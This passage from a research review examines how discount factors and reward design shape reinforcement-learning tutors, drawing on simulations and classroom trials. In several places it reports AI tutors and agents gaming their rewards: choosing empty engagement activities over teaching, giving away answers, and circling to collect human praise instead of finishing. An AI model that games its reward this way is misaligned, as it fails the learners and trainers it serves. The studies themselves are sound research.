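|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17% (unreliable) | 31% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 9B | 23% (unreliable) | 25% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 14B | 98% | 32% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 27B | 9% | 9% | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Before training, the two smallest models sent many empty messages (70% of all turns for the 4B model), so their rates of handing over solutions from that stage are too low. The 14B model improved greatly. The 27B model has the cleanest comparison. Training raised the student's learning gain but left the model's handover rate at 9%.

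Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL on their own problems. It gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for its starting model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had measured 29% for that same starting model, so the rates in the two papers aren't comparable. The newer paper's stricter definition probably explains much of the difference.

TutorRL gave away many solutions but still had a learning gain of 0.13 on the new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave away 5%, had a gain of 0.21. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts during the dialogue and that the measure is too weak to rank tutors.

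They therefore also used TutorMoments, a test that starts from real tutoring conversations and continues them with a different simulated student. Its score for avoiding excessive help runs from 0 to 1. They tested each tutor once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that explained the scoring criteria.

| Tutor | Plain prompt | Prompt with the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 27B model before training | 0.52 | 0.81 |
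| 27B model after training | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Training improved the model's behaviour with a student it hadn't been trained with, so it hadn't just adapted to one simulated student's weaknesses. But describing good tutoring in the untrained model's prompt had a slightly larger effect than training. Given the same description, the two general-purpose models outperformed the trained tutor. A prompt that describes good teaching can evidently get a tutor to withhold answers without any training on later learning.

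### Why requests for independent work disappeared

In the TutorMoments conversations with the plain prompt, explanations fell from 18.5% of the 27B model's moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although they were not named in the reward. Such requests make students write down their reasoning, which is what remains visible in the post-test.

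Requests for independent work fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the short episode. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit appears over several problems, and an EDUARDO episode contains only one. In the earlier repeated-problem example, teaching also lost at every γ when the episode had only one problem. To preserve requests for independent work, a designer would have to extend the episode or reward them directly.

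Macina and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a tutor on episodes with several problems. The tutor could also have stopped requesting independent work because guiding questions earned more reward within a single problem and gradually replaced other methods. Training a tutor on longer episodes could distinguish between these explanations. If the requests returned, they had likely disappeared because the original episodes ended after one problem.

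### Comparing short and long horizons

TutorRL and EDUARDO both give full weight to the end of a conversation, so neither shows what happens when a tutor is trained to look less far ahead. Alisky, Nguyen and Chen used a simple simulation to compare shorter and longer horizons in *RL for Adaptive Tutoring*, a Stanford University course report that has not been peer reviewed.

The simulation represents the student's mastery, frustration and confidence as numbers and contains no conversation. At each of 15 steps, the tutor picks one of five actions: give the answer, give a hint, ask a question, set an easier subproblem or do nothing. Giving the answer makes immediate success likely but adds little mastery. A student who succeeds without help can gain extra mastery. The reward combines learning and engagement, subtracts a penalty for unnecessary help and adds a bonus at the end for mastery.

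Two of the tutors looked only one step ahead. One imitated the actions with the highest immediate reward, and the other, a *contextual bandit*, learned from immediate rewards by trial and error. Two others were *deep Q-networks* (DQNs), neural networks that learn the long-run value of each action through the step-by-step Bellman update. Both used γ = 0.95, so at the first step the final bonus had about half its full weight. One of the DQNs had a memory of earlier steps. The average returns depended on how much students could benefit from struggling on their own:

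| Maximum benefit of struggle | DQN | DQN with memory | One-step imitation | One-step bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.08 | 15.39 | 15.03 | 14.15 |
| 0.08 | 17.55 | 16.74 | 15.96 | 15.82 |
| 0.20 | 18.52 | 17.84 | 17.02 | 16.38 |

The DQNs had the highest returns in every row. Alisky and colleagues expected the DQNs' lead to grow as struggling became more valuable, because the benefits of struggling come later. The DQN with memory increased its lead over imitation from 0.36 to 0.82. The other DQN's lead rose from 1.05 to 1.59, then slipped to 1.50.

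Students learned almost equally well with all of these tutors. At the highest benefit of struggle, final mastery was 0.94 with the better DQN, 0.94 with the bandit and 0.92 with imitation. Alisky and colleagues conclude that the DQNs reached the same result with less unnecessary help. This fits the comparison with imitation, which intervened on 44.5% of steps in the middle setting, compared with 33.5% for the better DQN. It fits the comparison with the bandit less well, since the bandit intervened less often than the DQN, on 27.4% of steps.

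The tutors differed most clearly in how often they set easier subproblems. Both DQNs did so on about 32% of steps, compared with 24% for the bandit, 16% for imitation, and less than 1% for a fixed rule that always favoured immediate results. Easier subproblems keep the student working without revealing the solution, and the DQNs assigned them a higher value than the one-step tutors did.

Another tutor learned long-run values from recorded sessions instead of by trying actions itself, and it had lower returns than both one-step tutors in every setting, so looking further ahead did not by itself guarantee higher returns. The DQNs also differed from the one-step tutors in how they learned. Training the same DQN with γ = 0 and γ = 0.95 would have isolated the effect of the horizon, but Alisky and colleagues kept γ at 0.95.

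### A long horizon with the wrong reward

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, tested what happens when a tutor looks far ahead but is rewarded only for engagement. In one simulation, a student can learn five concepts in a fixed order, and the tutor has five steps. At each step, the tutor can teach a concept for a reward of 0.6 or choose an activity that earns 1 but teaches nothing. The discount factor is 0.99.

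Always choosing the empty activity returns 4.90, while always teaching returns 2.94. No value of γ makes teaching return more, as in the earlier example of a tutor rewarded only for satisfaction. The trained tutor chose the empty activity 93% of the time on average.

Olukola and Rahimi kept the discount factor unchanged and added constraints. Their method, MC-CPO, limits how often engagement may occur without learning during training, and it lets the tutor teach a concept only after the student has mastered the ones before it. The share of empty activities fell to 30%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between training runs. As with EDUARDO, explicitly penalising the unwanted behaviour reduced it when a long horizon couldn't.

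They also built simulations from the records of two online learning platforms and report that MC-CPO increased mastery gains by 18% on one and 54% on the other. The second result calls for caution because the unconstrained tutor's return and constraint costs for that platform match those from an earlier, purely artificial simulation, even though the two are supposed to have different numbers of concepts. This may be a reporting error. None of the experiments tested the tutor on live students.

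### How a simulated student learns

In EDUARDO, training never changes the student model. The student improves on the post-test only by reading what it wrote during the dialogue. The test follows immediately, so the student has no time to forget, and it can read an explanation copied from the tutor as easily as one it worked out itself.

The student in this test can't forget, which could be why telling and teaching produced the same learning gain. If people remember less of a solution they only copied, a test a week later would reward teaching more than telling, even without a separate condition against giving away answers. The delayed reward may therefore have failed partly because it was tested on a student that can't forget. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already suggested a delayed test on new problems as a better measure, but EDUARDO tested on new problems without the delay.

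Simulated students can also make tutors look better than they are. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, warn that some simulated students only pretend to be confused, while others reveal knowledge they aren't supposed to have. Teachers have noticed that simulated students are unrealistically attentive, and comparisons with real students have found that the two groups make different mistakes and learn differently. A tutor trained on such a student could learn that patient questioning always works, because the student never gets bored and leaves.

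A reward for each reply, like the one Scarlatos and colleagues used, is easier to exploit, while a reward at the end of a dialogue depends more on the simulated student being realistic. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only ten measured learning in people. Just one of the ten tested whether students could apply what they learned to new material or still remembered it later.

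## Do real students learn more when later learning is the goal?

Some adaptive tutors have improved real students' results on later tests, but none of the trials described here varied the discount factor. The strongest evidence comes from a five-month course in Taipei, where the tutor's reward did not include the final exam. In a smaller trial, a policy trained directly on delayed learning gains did no better than choosing activities at random. Unlike the simulated students used to train many tutors, the students in these trials could forget, get bored or leave.

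### Felt learning and measured learning

Training a model on students' immediate satisfaction or success harms learning only if students prefer, or do better with, something that teaches them less. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found such a case in *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom*. They randomly divided students in an introductory physics course at Harvard into two groups. For one topic, the first group worked on problems in class while the second watched a polished lecture on the same material. For the next topic, the groups swapped.

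Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, but they rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. A teacher rewarded for those ratings would have switched to lecturing.

The ratings and the test both came at the end of each class, so the conflict had little to do with delay. Replacing the rating with the test score would have resolved the conflict, but raising the discount factor would not have.

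*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) examines success during practice. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics with one of two tutors based on GPT-4, or with only their notes and textbook. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor's prompt included hints from teachers and an instruction not to give away the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

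| Compared with no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Both tutors raised practice scores and neither raised exam scores, so practice scores would have been a poor reward for deciding whether to use AI. They did rank the two tutors correctly, because GPT Tutor had better results both in practice and on the exam. The tutors differed in their prompts, not their training, so the experiment tests teaching behaviour rather than a reward or a discount factor.

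Engagement can be a similarly misleading measure of learning. Adak and colleagues describe a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a tutor in which two chatbots work through a script with the student. It engaged students more than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term.

### A policy trained on delayed rewards

If ratings and practice scores can mislead, designers can instead reward a tutor for what students have learned by the end. In *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019) did this with Deep Thought, a program that teaches logic proofs to undergraduates at North Carolina State University. Before each problem, the program chose whether the student should solve it or study a worked example, in which the program demonstrates an expert solution step by step. It made about 19 such choices per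 student, over an average of two hours.

Showing a student a worked example instead of posing a problem resembles giving an answer instead of a hint, but it isn't necessarily worse for learning. Earlier studies often found that students learned as much from examples as from solving problems, and in less time.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues trained their policies on records of 786 students from five semesters. They used records because they thought letting the algorithm experiment on live students might be unethical, and they doubted that anyone could simulate students accurately enough. The algorithm was a deep Q-network, as in the simulation by Alisky and colleagues, and it used 142 features of the student's work, such as the time spent on each step and the number of hints requested.

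In spring 2018, researchers randomly assigned 84 students either to a policy trained on delayed rewards or to one that chose between problems and worked examples by a virtual coin toss. Seventy-four students finished. The trained policy assigned fewer worked examples (an average of 6.9, compared with 7.9), but the two groups' results did not differ significantly (p = 0.109). The policy's effect also did not differ significantly between stronger and weaker students.

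The coin toss was a hard baseline to beat because choosing randomly between examples and problems comes close to alternating them, which some research on learning recommends. The experiment found no evidence that a policy trained on delayed rewards improved on this reasonable teaching, but it had too few students to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Inferring immediate rewards from a final result

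When the only result comes at the end, it is hard to tell how much each of the 19 choices contributed to it. A simulated session can be repeated thousands of times until lucky results average out, but the recorded sessions of 786 students can't be repeated. The length of the session was probably a smaller obstacle, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for instance, a final reward would keep 83% of its weight at the first choice.

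Sanz Ausin and colleagues therefore estimated how much each choice had contributed. Let r be a list of the unknown immediate rewards for all choices by all students, and R a list of the students' observed delayed rewards. They assumed that

R = Dr + ε

where ε is random noise and each row of D contains the powers of γ for one student's choices. The discounted sum of a student's immediate rewards should therefore equal that student's delayed reward, apart from the noise.

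This leaves far more unknowns than equations, so the method needs another assumption. It treats the immediate rewards as a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. Let μ be the rewards expected before seeing any results, C a matrix of how strongly the rewards should vary together, and σ² the variance of the noise. The estimate is then

E[r | R] = μ + CDᵀ(DCDᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹(R − Dμ)

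where I is the identity matrix. The last bracket is the difference between the observed results and the ones that μ predicts. The terms before it divide that difference among the individual choices.

For example, suppose two students study the same worked example in the same situation. One then solves a hard problem and has a final result of 10, while the other solves an easy problem and has a final result of 4. Assume that γ = 1, there is no noise, and all three rewards have an expected value of 0 and the same uncertainty.

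From the first student alone, the method would credit the example and the hard problem with 5 each. With both students, it assigns 4.67 to the example, 5.33 to the hard problem and −0.67 to the easy problem. These values add up to both students' results, and the method attributes the lower result to the easy problem. With hundreds of students, many sessions share some of the same activities, which helps the method separate their effects in the same way.

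The inferred rewards still have to add up to the final result, so the goal remains the same. But they arrive immediately after each choice, so the algorithm doesn't have to carry credit back from the end of the session. Sanz Ausin and colleagues mainly changed how credit is assigned. They did not make the algorithm look further ahead or reward a different outcome.

In autumn 2018, they assigned 98 new students to a policy trained on inferred rewards or to the coin toss, and 84 finished. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly overall. But among the 42 students with the higher initial scores, those with the trained policy did better (p = 0.024). The difference among the other 42 was not significant (p = 0.516).

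Sanz Ausin and colleagues conclude that the inferred rewards were crucial, but their evidence is indirect. They compared each policy only with the coin toss, and they tested the two policies in different semesters with different students. A significant result in only one experiment does not establish that one policy is better than the other. The benefit also appeared in only one of two subgroups, each with about 20 students per policy.

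Among the stronger students in the second experiment, the trained policy and the coin toss assigned similar numbers of problems and examples. Sanz Ausin and colleagues infer that the timing matters rather than the number of each. This is plausible, but a chance difference between small groups could produce the same result.

### Learning more or learning faster

The reward in both experiments was based on *learning efficiency*, the score on the last problem of a level divided by the minutes spent on that level. Students had to solve that problem without help. Learning efficiency was also the measure of whether a policy had succeeded.

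A policy can therefore increase efficiency by saving time, even if students score lower. A student who scores 80 after 20 minutes has an efficiency of 4 points per minute, while one who scores 90 after 30 minutes has an efficiency of 3. Scores ran from −100 to 100, and a student with a negative score gets a better efficiency by taking longer. A score of −60 gives −6 points per minute after 10 minutes but −2 after 30.

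This was more than a theoretical possibility, because the stronger students with the coin toss had an average efficiency of −0.72. Those with the trained policy averaged 2.92. The difference may reflect better proofs, faster work or both. This reward would give a tutor choosing between an answer and a hint another reason to give the answer, since it penalizes the time a student spends struggling even if the student learns more from the struggle.

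### Earlier trials with immediate and delayed rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning: the Sooner the Better, or the Later the Better?* (2016), Shen and Chi compared immediate and delayed rewards in a logic tutor. They divided students into fast and slow groups. Slow students learned more under some of the tutor's policies than others, while fast students learned about equally well under all of them.

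Shen (2018), in *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, returned to the question in a series of four classroom experiments with Deep Thought. The policies again chose between worked examples and problems, but the measure of success was an in-class exam. Immediate reward produced a more effective policy than delayed reward, but only among students who were sensitive to the choice of policy.

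The policy with immediate rewards led to better results on the exam, which was itself a later outcome, so this result doesn't contradict the case for rewarding later learning. Immediate rewards made it easier to tell which choices had helped, and that evidently mattered more than any loss from measuring progress too early. The comparison is between rewards, so it can't show what a different γ would have done with either one.

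Delayed rewards have also worked with real students. Shen describes a 2011 study in which Min Chi and colleagues used delayed rewards to train policies for Cordillera, a physics tutor that converses with students. Students learned significantly more with these policies than with the tutor's previous ones. The previous policies may have been easier to beat than a sensible random choice, which could explain why Sanz Ausin and colleagues got a different result.

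*Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviews trials that used reinforcement learning to decide the order of teaching activities. In more than half of the studies, the trained policy significantly outperformed its baseline. The method worked best when researchers had constrained it with theories from psychology and research on learning. Shen gives a less favourable assessment, reporting that most earlier work with fully observable student states found no significant difference in learning between trained and random policies. The two assessments cover different sets of studies, and Shen's refers only to random baselines.

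Counting successful trials can't show whether looking further ahead helps, because the trained policies differ from their baselines in many other ways, including how they adapt to each student.

### Test scores and helpful replies in one reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) used a reward that included both later learning and immediate satisfaction. Their Stanford University program taught children in grades 3 to 5 about volume through a story. A chatbot playing a monster answered the children's messages with a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or just a smiley face. A policy trained with PPO chose among the four.

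The reward for each child had four parts:

- 1 point for every question out of eight that the child answered wrongly before the lesson and correctly after it
- 0.1 points for every reply that the child marked as helpful
- a deduction of 0.013 points for every hint
- a deduction of 8 points if the child quit

Ten replies marked as helpful earned the same reward as one newly correct answer. The penalty for each hint was small, and it took about 77 hints to cancel out one correct answer. The penalty when a child quit was as large as the maximum reward from the whole test, which strongly discouraged the policy from frustrating children until they left.

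The test part was flawed because it ignored questions that a child answered correctly before the lesson but incorrectly afterwards. A child who gained one correct answer and lost another still earned 1 point, even though their total score hadn't changed, so inconsistent guessing could look like learning.

The chatbot sometimes withheld help successfully. When one child asked whether to multiply or divide, it offered only encouragement, and the child then found the right answer. The policy was more likely to give direct hints to children with higher initial scores, and to ask guiding questions of children with lower scores and more math anxiety.

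In the first of two studies, the policy kept learning from new children. In the second, a fixed policy derived from the first study taught a new, more diverse group. The control groups did the same mathematics task without a story, a chatbot or hints.

| | Children | Average gain, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, control | 68 | 0.44 |
| Study 1, chatbot | 258 | 0.84 |
| Study 2, control | 18 | −0.22 |
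| Study 2, chatbot | 17 | 0.70 |

Neither difference was significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.28). Children who started with at most two correct answers seemed to benefit most from the chatbot, gaining an average of 2.0 points in the first study and 2.3 in the second. However, only seven such children used the chatbot in the second study, and the difference from the control group was no longer significant after Ruan and colleagues corrected for testing several groups.

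The trial could not show whether the reward was responsible for any benefit, because the children with the chatbot also got a story and help that the others lacked, and they spent longer on the task. Testing the reward would require a second chatbot with the same story and the same four types of reply, trained only on whether children marked its replies as helpful. The trial is better evidence about adaptive teaching as a package, although its results are inconclusive about that too.

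The children who seemed to benefit also differ from those who did in the logic experiments. Sanz Ausin and colleagues found a benefit among stronger students, while Shen and Chi found that the choice of policy made a difference for slower students. The subjects and the tutors differ, so all of these results could be right. But the trials are small and the group that benefits changes from one to the next, so chance is a serious alternative explanation.

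### Five months of adaptive practice

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest of these trials, which took place in Taipei. From January to June 2025, students at ten high schools took a course in Python programming. They all had the same lectures and the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o, which was told not to give an answer until the student had made a substantial effort. Chung and colleagues randomly assigned each student either a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or a sequence in which a reinforcement-learning system chose the difficulty of each problem.

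Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive practice scored 0.156 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed sequence (p < 0.05), or 0.150 higher after adjusting for differences in background, school and grade. A gain of 0.15 would put the average student with adaptive practice ahead of about 56% of the fixed-sequence group. Chung and colleagues equate it to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion relies on average yearly progress in other subjects and countries, so it is only a rough guide for a Python course.

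The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 participants, for reasons such as dropping out, suspected cheating or taking a version of the course that wasn't comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The gain was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and close to zero (0.008) for students who already knew some Python.

The system learned from a reward that measured whether each problem had the right difficulty for the student at that moment, not from exam scores. To judge difficulty, the system estimated how many serious attempts the student would need on a standard problem, using a language model to separate real changes to the code from corrected typos.

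Let x be the share of a student's possible improvement in a module that is still to come, which starts at 1. Chung and colleagues assumed that a problem of difficulty a, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, reduces x to

x × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

where τ is the student's learning speed. For a student with τ = 0.2, an easy problem reduces x from 1 to 0.79 and a very hard one reduces it to 0.43. The right difficulty is easy while x is above 0.6, medium down to 0.4, hard down to 0.2, and very hard after that. A problem at the right level earns a reward of 1, and each level of mismatch costs 0.25.

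Before each choice, the system simulated the next ten problems and added up their rewards with γ = 1. This look-ahead could help only because x was uncertain. If x were known exactly, always picking a problem at the right level would be optimal for every γ from 0 to 1, because such a problem earns the maximum reward of 1 whatever the student's progress. A very hard problem would speed up a new student's progress in the model, but it would earn only 0.25 now and could not raise any later reward above 1.

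The Taipei trial therefore tested adaptive teaching with a well-designed immediate reward. Chung and colleagues based the reward on the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. The theory predicts which problems will help later, so the reward could account for later learning without a long horizon. This fits the finding by Doroudi and colleagues that such systems do best when guided by research on learning.

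Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, but those with adaptive practice spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, because they did not assign engagement at random. If it is causal, a reward for learning per minute, like the one in Deep Thought, would have penalised the extra engagement that helped these students.

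Giving students a chatbot doesn't guarantee that kind of engagement. Adak and colleagues report that long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, did not automatically lead students to have substantial tutoring conversations with it. Trials as long as the one in Taipei are uncommon. Chung and colleagues examined 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning performance from a recent review, and 31 lasted eight weeks or less.

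### When to let students use a chatbot

A tutor can also encourage independent work by controlling when students can use AI. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested this with 105 university students. The students read three short texts about social media and self-image and had to answer three multiple-choice questions on each before moving on. One group always had a chatbot and another never did. For the third group, a policy trained with PPO determined when the chatbot was unlocked for each text.

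After a drawing activity to distract them, all the students answered further questions without AI. They also judged whether each of their answers was right. Eight questions counted towards the results:

| Access to the chatbot | Students | Correct answers | Correct self-judgements | Requests to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 36 | 4.03 | 5.17 | 11.25 |
| Timed by the policy | 37 | 5.11 | 5.95 | 2.46 |
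| Never | 32 | 5.25 | 5.84 | 0 |

Students with timed access did significantly better than those who always had the chatbot (p = 0.014), and they judged their own answers more accurately. But they did no better than students who never had it, so timed access avoided most of the harm from unlimited access without adding a measurable benefit. The result for GPT Tutor in Turkey was similar. About 43% of the students with timed access never used the chatbot, which made their experience much like that of the group without it.

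Rotter and colleagues also report that students with timed access made fewer mistakes while working on the texts than students without AI. This difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for gender, which was unevenly distributed among the groups.

The policy's reward did not depend on the later test. Rotter and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, based on theories of learning. The policy received a large reward when a student completed a text and a small penalty for time. It lost reward for unlocking the chatbot early or before the student had made a mistake, and gained some for unlocking it afterwards. It also received a small bonus for varying access between texts.

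According to the *productive failure* theory behind some of these rules, people learn more from an explanation if they have first struggled with the problem. Since the reward already favoured waiting for a mistake, the policy did not have to learn from later results that waiting helps. The experiment compared this policy only with constant access and no access. A simple rule that unlocked the chatbot after the first wrong answer might have worked just as well, and comparing the two would show whether reinforcement learning added anything. The study tests the timing of help and provides little evidence about the discount factor or about rewarding later learning.

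Differences between sessions could also have affected the comparison, because there were only nine sessions and everyone in a session had the same type of access. The experimenters strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they had it, which may have made unlimited access look worse than it would be in ordinary study. The experiment took less than an hour on average, too short to show what students would remember a week later.

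The policy had learned from simulated students, with settings based on a pilot study of nine people. Real students noticed how it worked, and one admitted being tempted to answer wrongly on purpose because a few mistakes would unlock the chatbot.

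## When is it better for a model to look less far ahead?

Looking less far ahead can help when predictions about later steps are unreliable, when constant praise lets a model earn more reward by never finishing a task, or when a long plan would exploit a flaw in the reward. But in all these cases, a shorter horizon also removes the incentive to teach, unless the immediate reward already reflects what the student will gain later.

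### Errors that grow with distance

Suppose a tutor plans with a learned model of its student that predicts each response correctly with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the probability that every prediction is right is 0.60 over ten responses and 0.08 over fifty, so a plan that depends on the fiftieth response is unreliable.

Noise in the rewards also adds up. If every reward has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in an endless discounted return has standard deviation σ/√(1−γ²), which is 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99. Telling a good policy from a lucky one therefore usually takes more sessions when γ is higher.

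Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning with a lower discount factor can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged with a higher discount factor. They distinguish the *evaluation* discount factor, γ_eval, which defines how good a policy is, from the *guidance* discount factor, γ, which the algorithm uses to plan. The *planning loss* is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one, measured with γ_eval in the real environment.

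They explain the effect as overfitting. Suppose the algorithm knows the rewards but has to estimate which state follows each action. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), because the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and mistaken predictions about the next state don't affect that. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the predictions. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could normally be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. With more candidates, the algorithm is more likely to pick one that looks best only because of accidents in the data.

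Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, N the number of candidate policies at a given γ, and n the number of observations of each action in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

R_max [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(ln(2SAN/δ)/2n)

The first term is the loss from using a shorter horizon than the one used for evaluation. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0.99. More data does not reduce it.

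The square-root term is the loss caused by errors in the model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon and shrinks as data accumulates. If N stayed constant, the best horizon according to this formula would be proportional to √n, so four times as much data would justify looking twice as far ahead.

The formula is too loose to choose a γ in practice. With ten states, two actions, ten observations of each action in each state, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies as candidates, the formula's term for model errors is about 165 at γ = 0.9. The actual loss can't exceed 100, because that is the most any policy can earn.

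Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on 1,000 random problems of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99. As γ rose, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real problem it improved at first and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the algorithm had more data.

The benefit of a lower γ has to outweigh its bias towards quick rewards. In the endless tutoring example, training with γ = 0.85 favours giving answers. Under γ_eval = 0.99, giving answers is worth 80 and teaching is worth 97.9. More data can't close this gap of 17.9, because it comes from the low γ rather than from errors. Lowering γ this far makes sense only if errors at a higher γ would reduce the value by more than 17.9.

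When the model is accurate, a short horizon saves computation but isn't needed to limit the effect of model errors. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and of the transitions between states that limit the loss from using a short horizon with an accurate model.

### Discounting as a penalty on value estimates

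Many algorithms learn values directly through step-by-step updates, without a model of the world. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for these updates, lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ is the same as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of λV(s)², where

λ = (γ_eval − γ)/2γ

The rewards and the learning rate must also be rescaled. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9, for example, corresponds to λ = 0.05 with rewards 1.1 times as large. The penalty pulls value estimates towards zero, which stops a few chance results from producing extreme estimates. Techniques that restrain a model in this way are called *regularisation*.

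The equivalence also works in reverse, so a penalty on value estimates can make training short-sighted. Solving the formula for γ gives γ = γ_eval/(1 + 2λ). If a developer sets the discount factor to 0.95 and adds a penalty with λ = 0.05, the tutor ranks its options as if the discount factor were 0.864. In the endless tutoring example, teaching ranks higher only when the discount factor is above 0.894, so this tutor would give answers even though its stated discount factor is high enough to favor teaching.

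Amit and colleagues tested lower discount factors on 1,000 random four-by-four grids. When data was scarce, using a discount factor below 0.99 brought the value estimates closer to the true values at 0.99. This helped most when the data covered all states evenly and when the learner moved between parts of the grid so slowly that a short record covered little of it. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well.

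Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and judged them by total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot called Ant. Results varied so much between tasks that the researchers recommend searching for γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

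A shorter horizon may also be especially useful when the model can't observe the full state, as Lefebvre and Durand (2025) find in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. A tutor that sees only a transcript, for example, never observes the full state.

The planning horizon can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans less far ahead where more accumulates. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A tutor built on the same principle could plan a whole lesson for a familiar student but only the next few replies for a new one.

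It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. GRPO, for example, scores completed attempts and doesn't use a learned model to predict later steps. Noise in the final reward still matters, but prediction errors have less opportunity to build up. In the AppWorld experiments, lowering γ reduced average completion rates.

### When praise makes it profitable not to finish

Some systems learn from a person who watches them and presses keys to reward or punish what they do. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that people reward more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were teaching programs that couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

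This generosity causes a problem when a task ends at a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns positive reward each time around a *positive circuit*. With γ = 1, going around it forever has an infinite return, which is more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each of five steps towards a goal and 10 for the sixth step, which reaches it. The trainer also gives occasional encouragement while the robot wanders in a circle, and this reward averages 0.5 per step.

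| γ | Going to the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 14.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | infinite |

Circling is better than going to the goal when γ is above about 0.961, even though the trainer rewarded every step towards the goal more than any step of the circle.

Knox and Stone first looked for this effect in mountain car, where a simulated car has to build up speed to get over a hill. They trained new agents with different discount factors on the rewards that 19 people had given to a myopic learner. With γ = 1, all 19 sets of rewards led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. As γ rose, the agents collected more human reward but drove worse. However, the trainers might have given different rewards if they had been watching a less myopic agent.

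In the next experiment, people recruited online trained an agent whose discount factor (γ) was already set to the value being tested. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped after the agent had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained across five values of γ.

Success fell as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers tried to adapt, and most of those with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. But half of all the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

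With a high γ, a tutoring model could earn more reward by prolonging a session than by finishing it, if the session ends when the student solves the problem and the student rates every reply positively. This incentive depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 5 to every score from a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but if the scores are summed over a conversation, it strongly favours long conversations.

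### Why removing the end of the task helped

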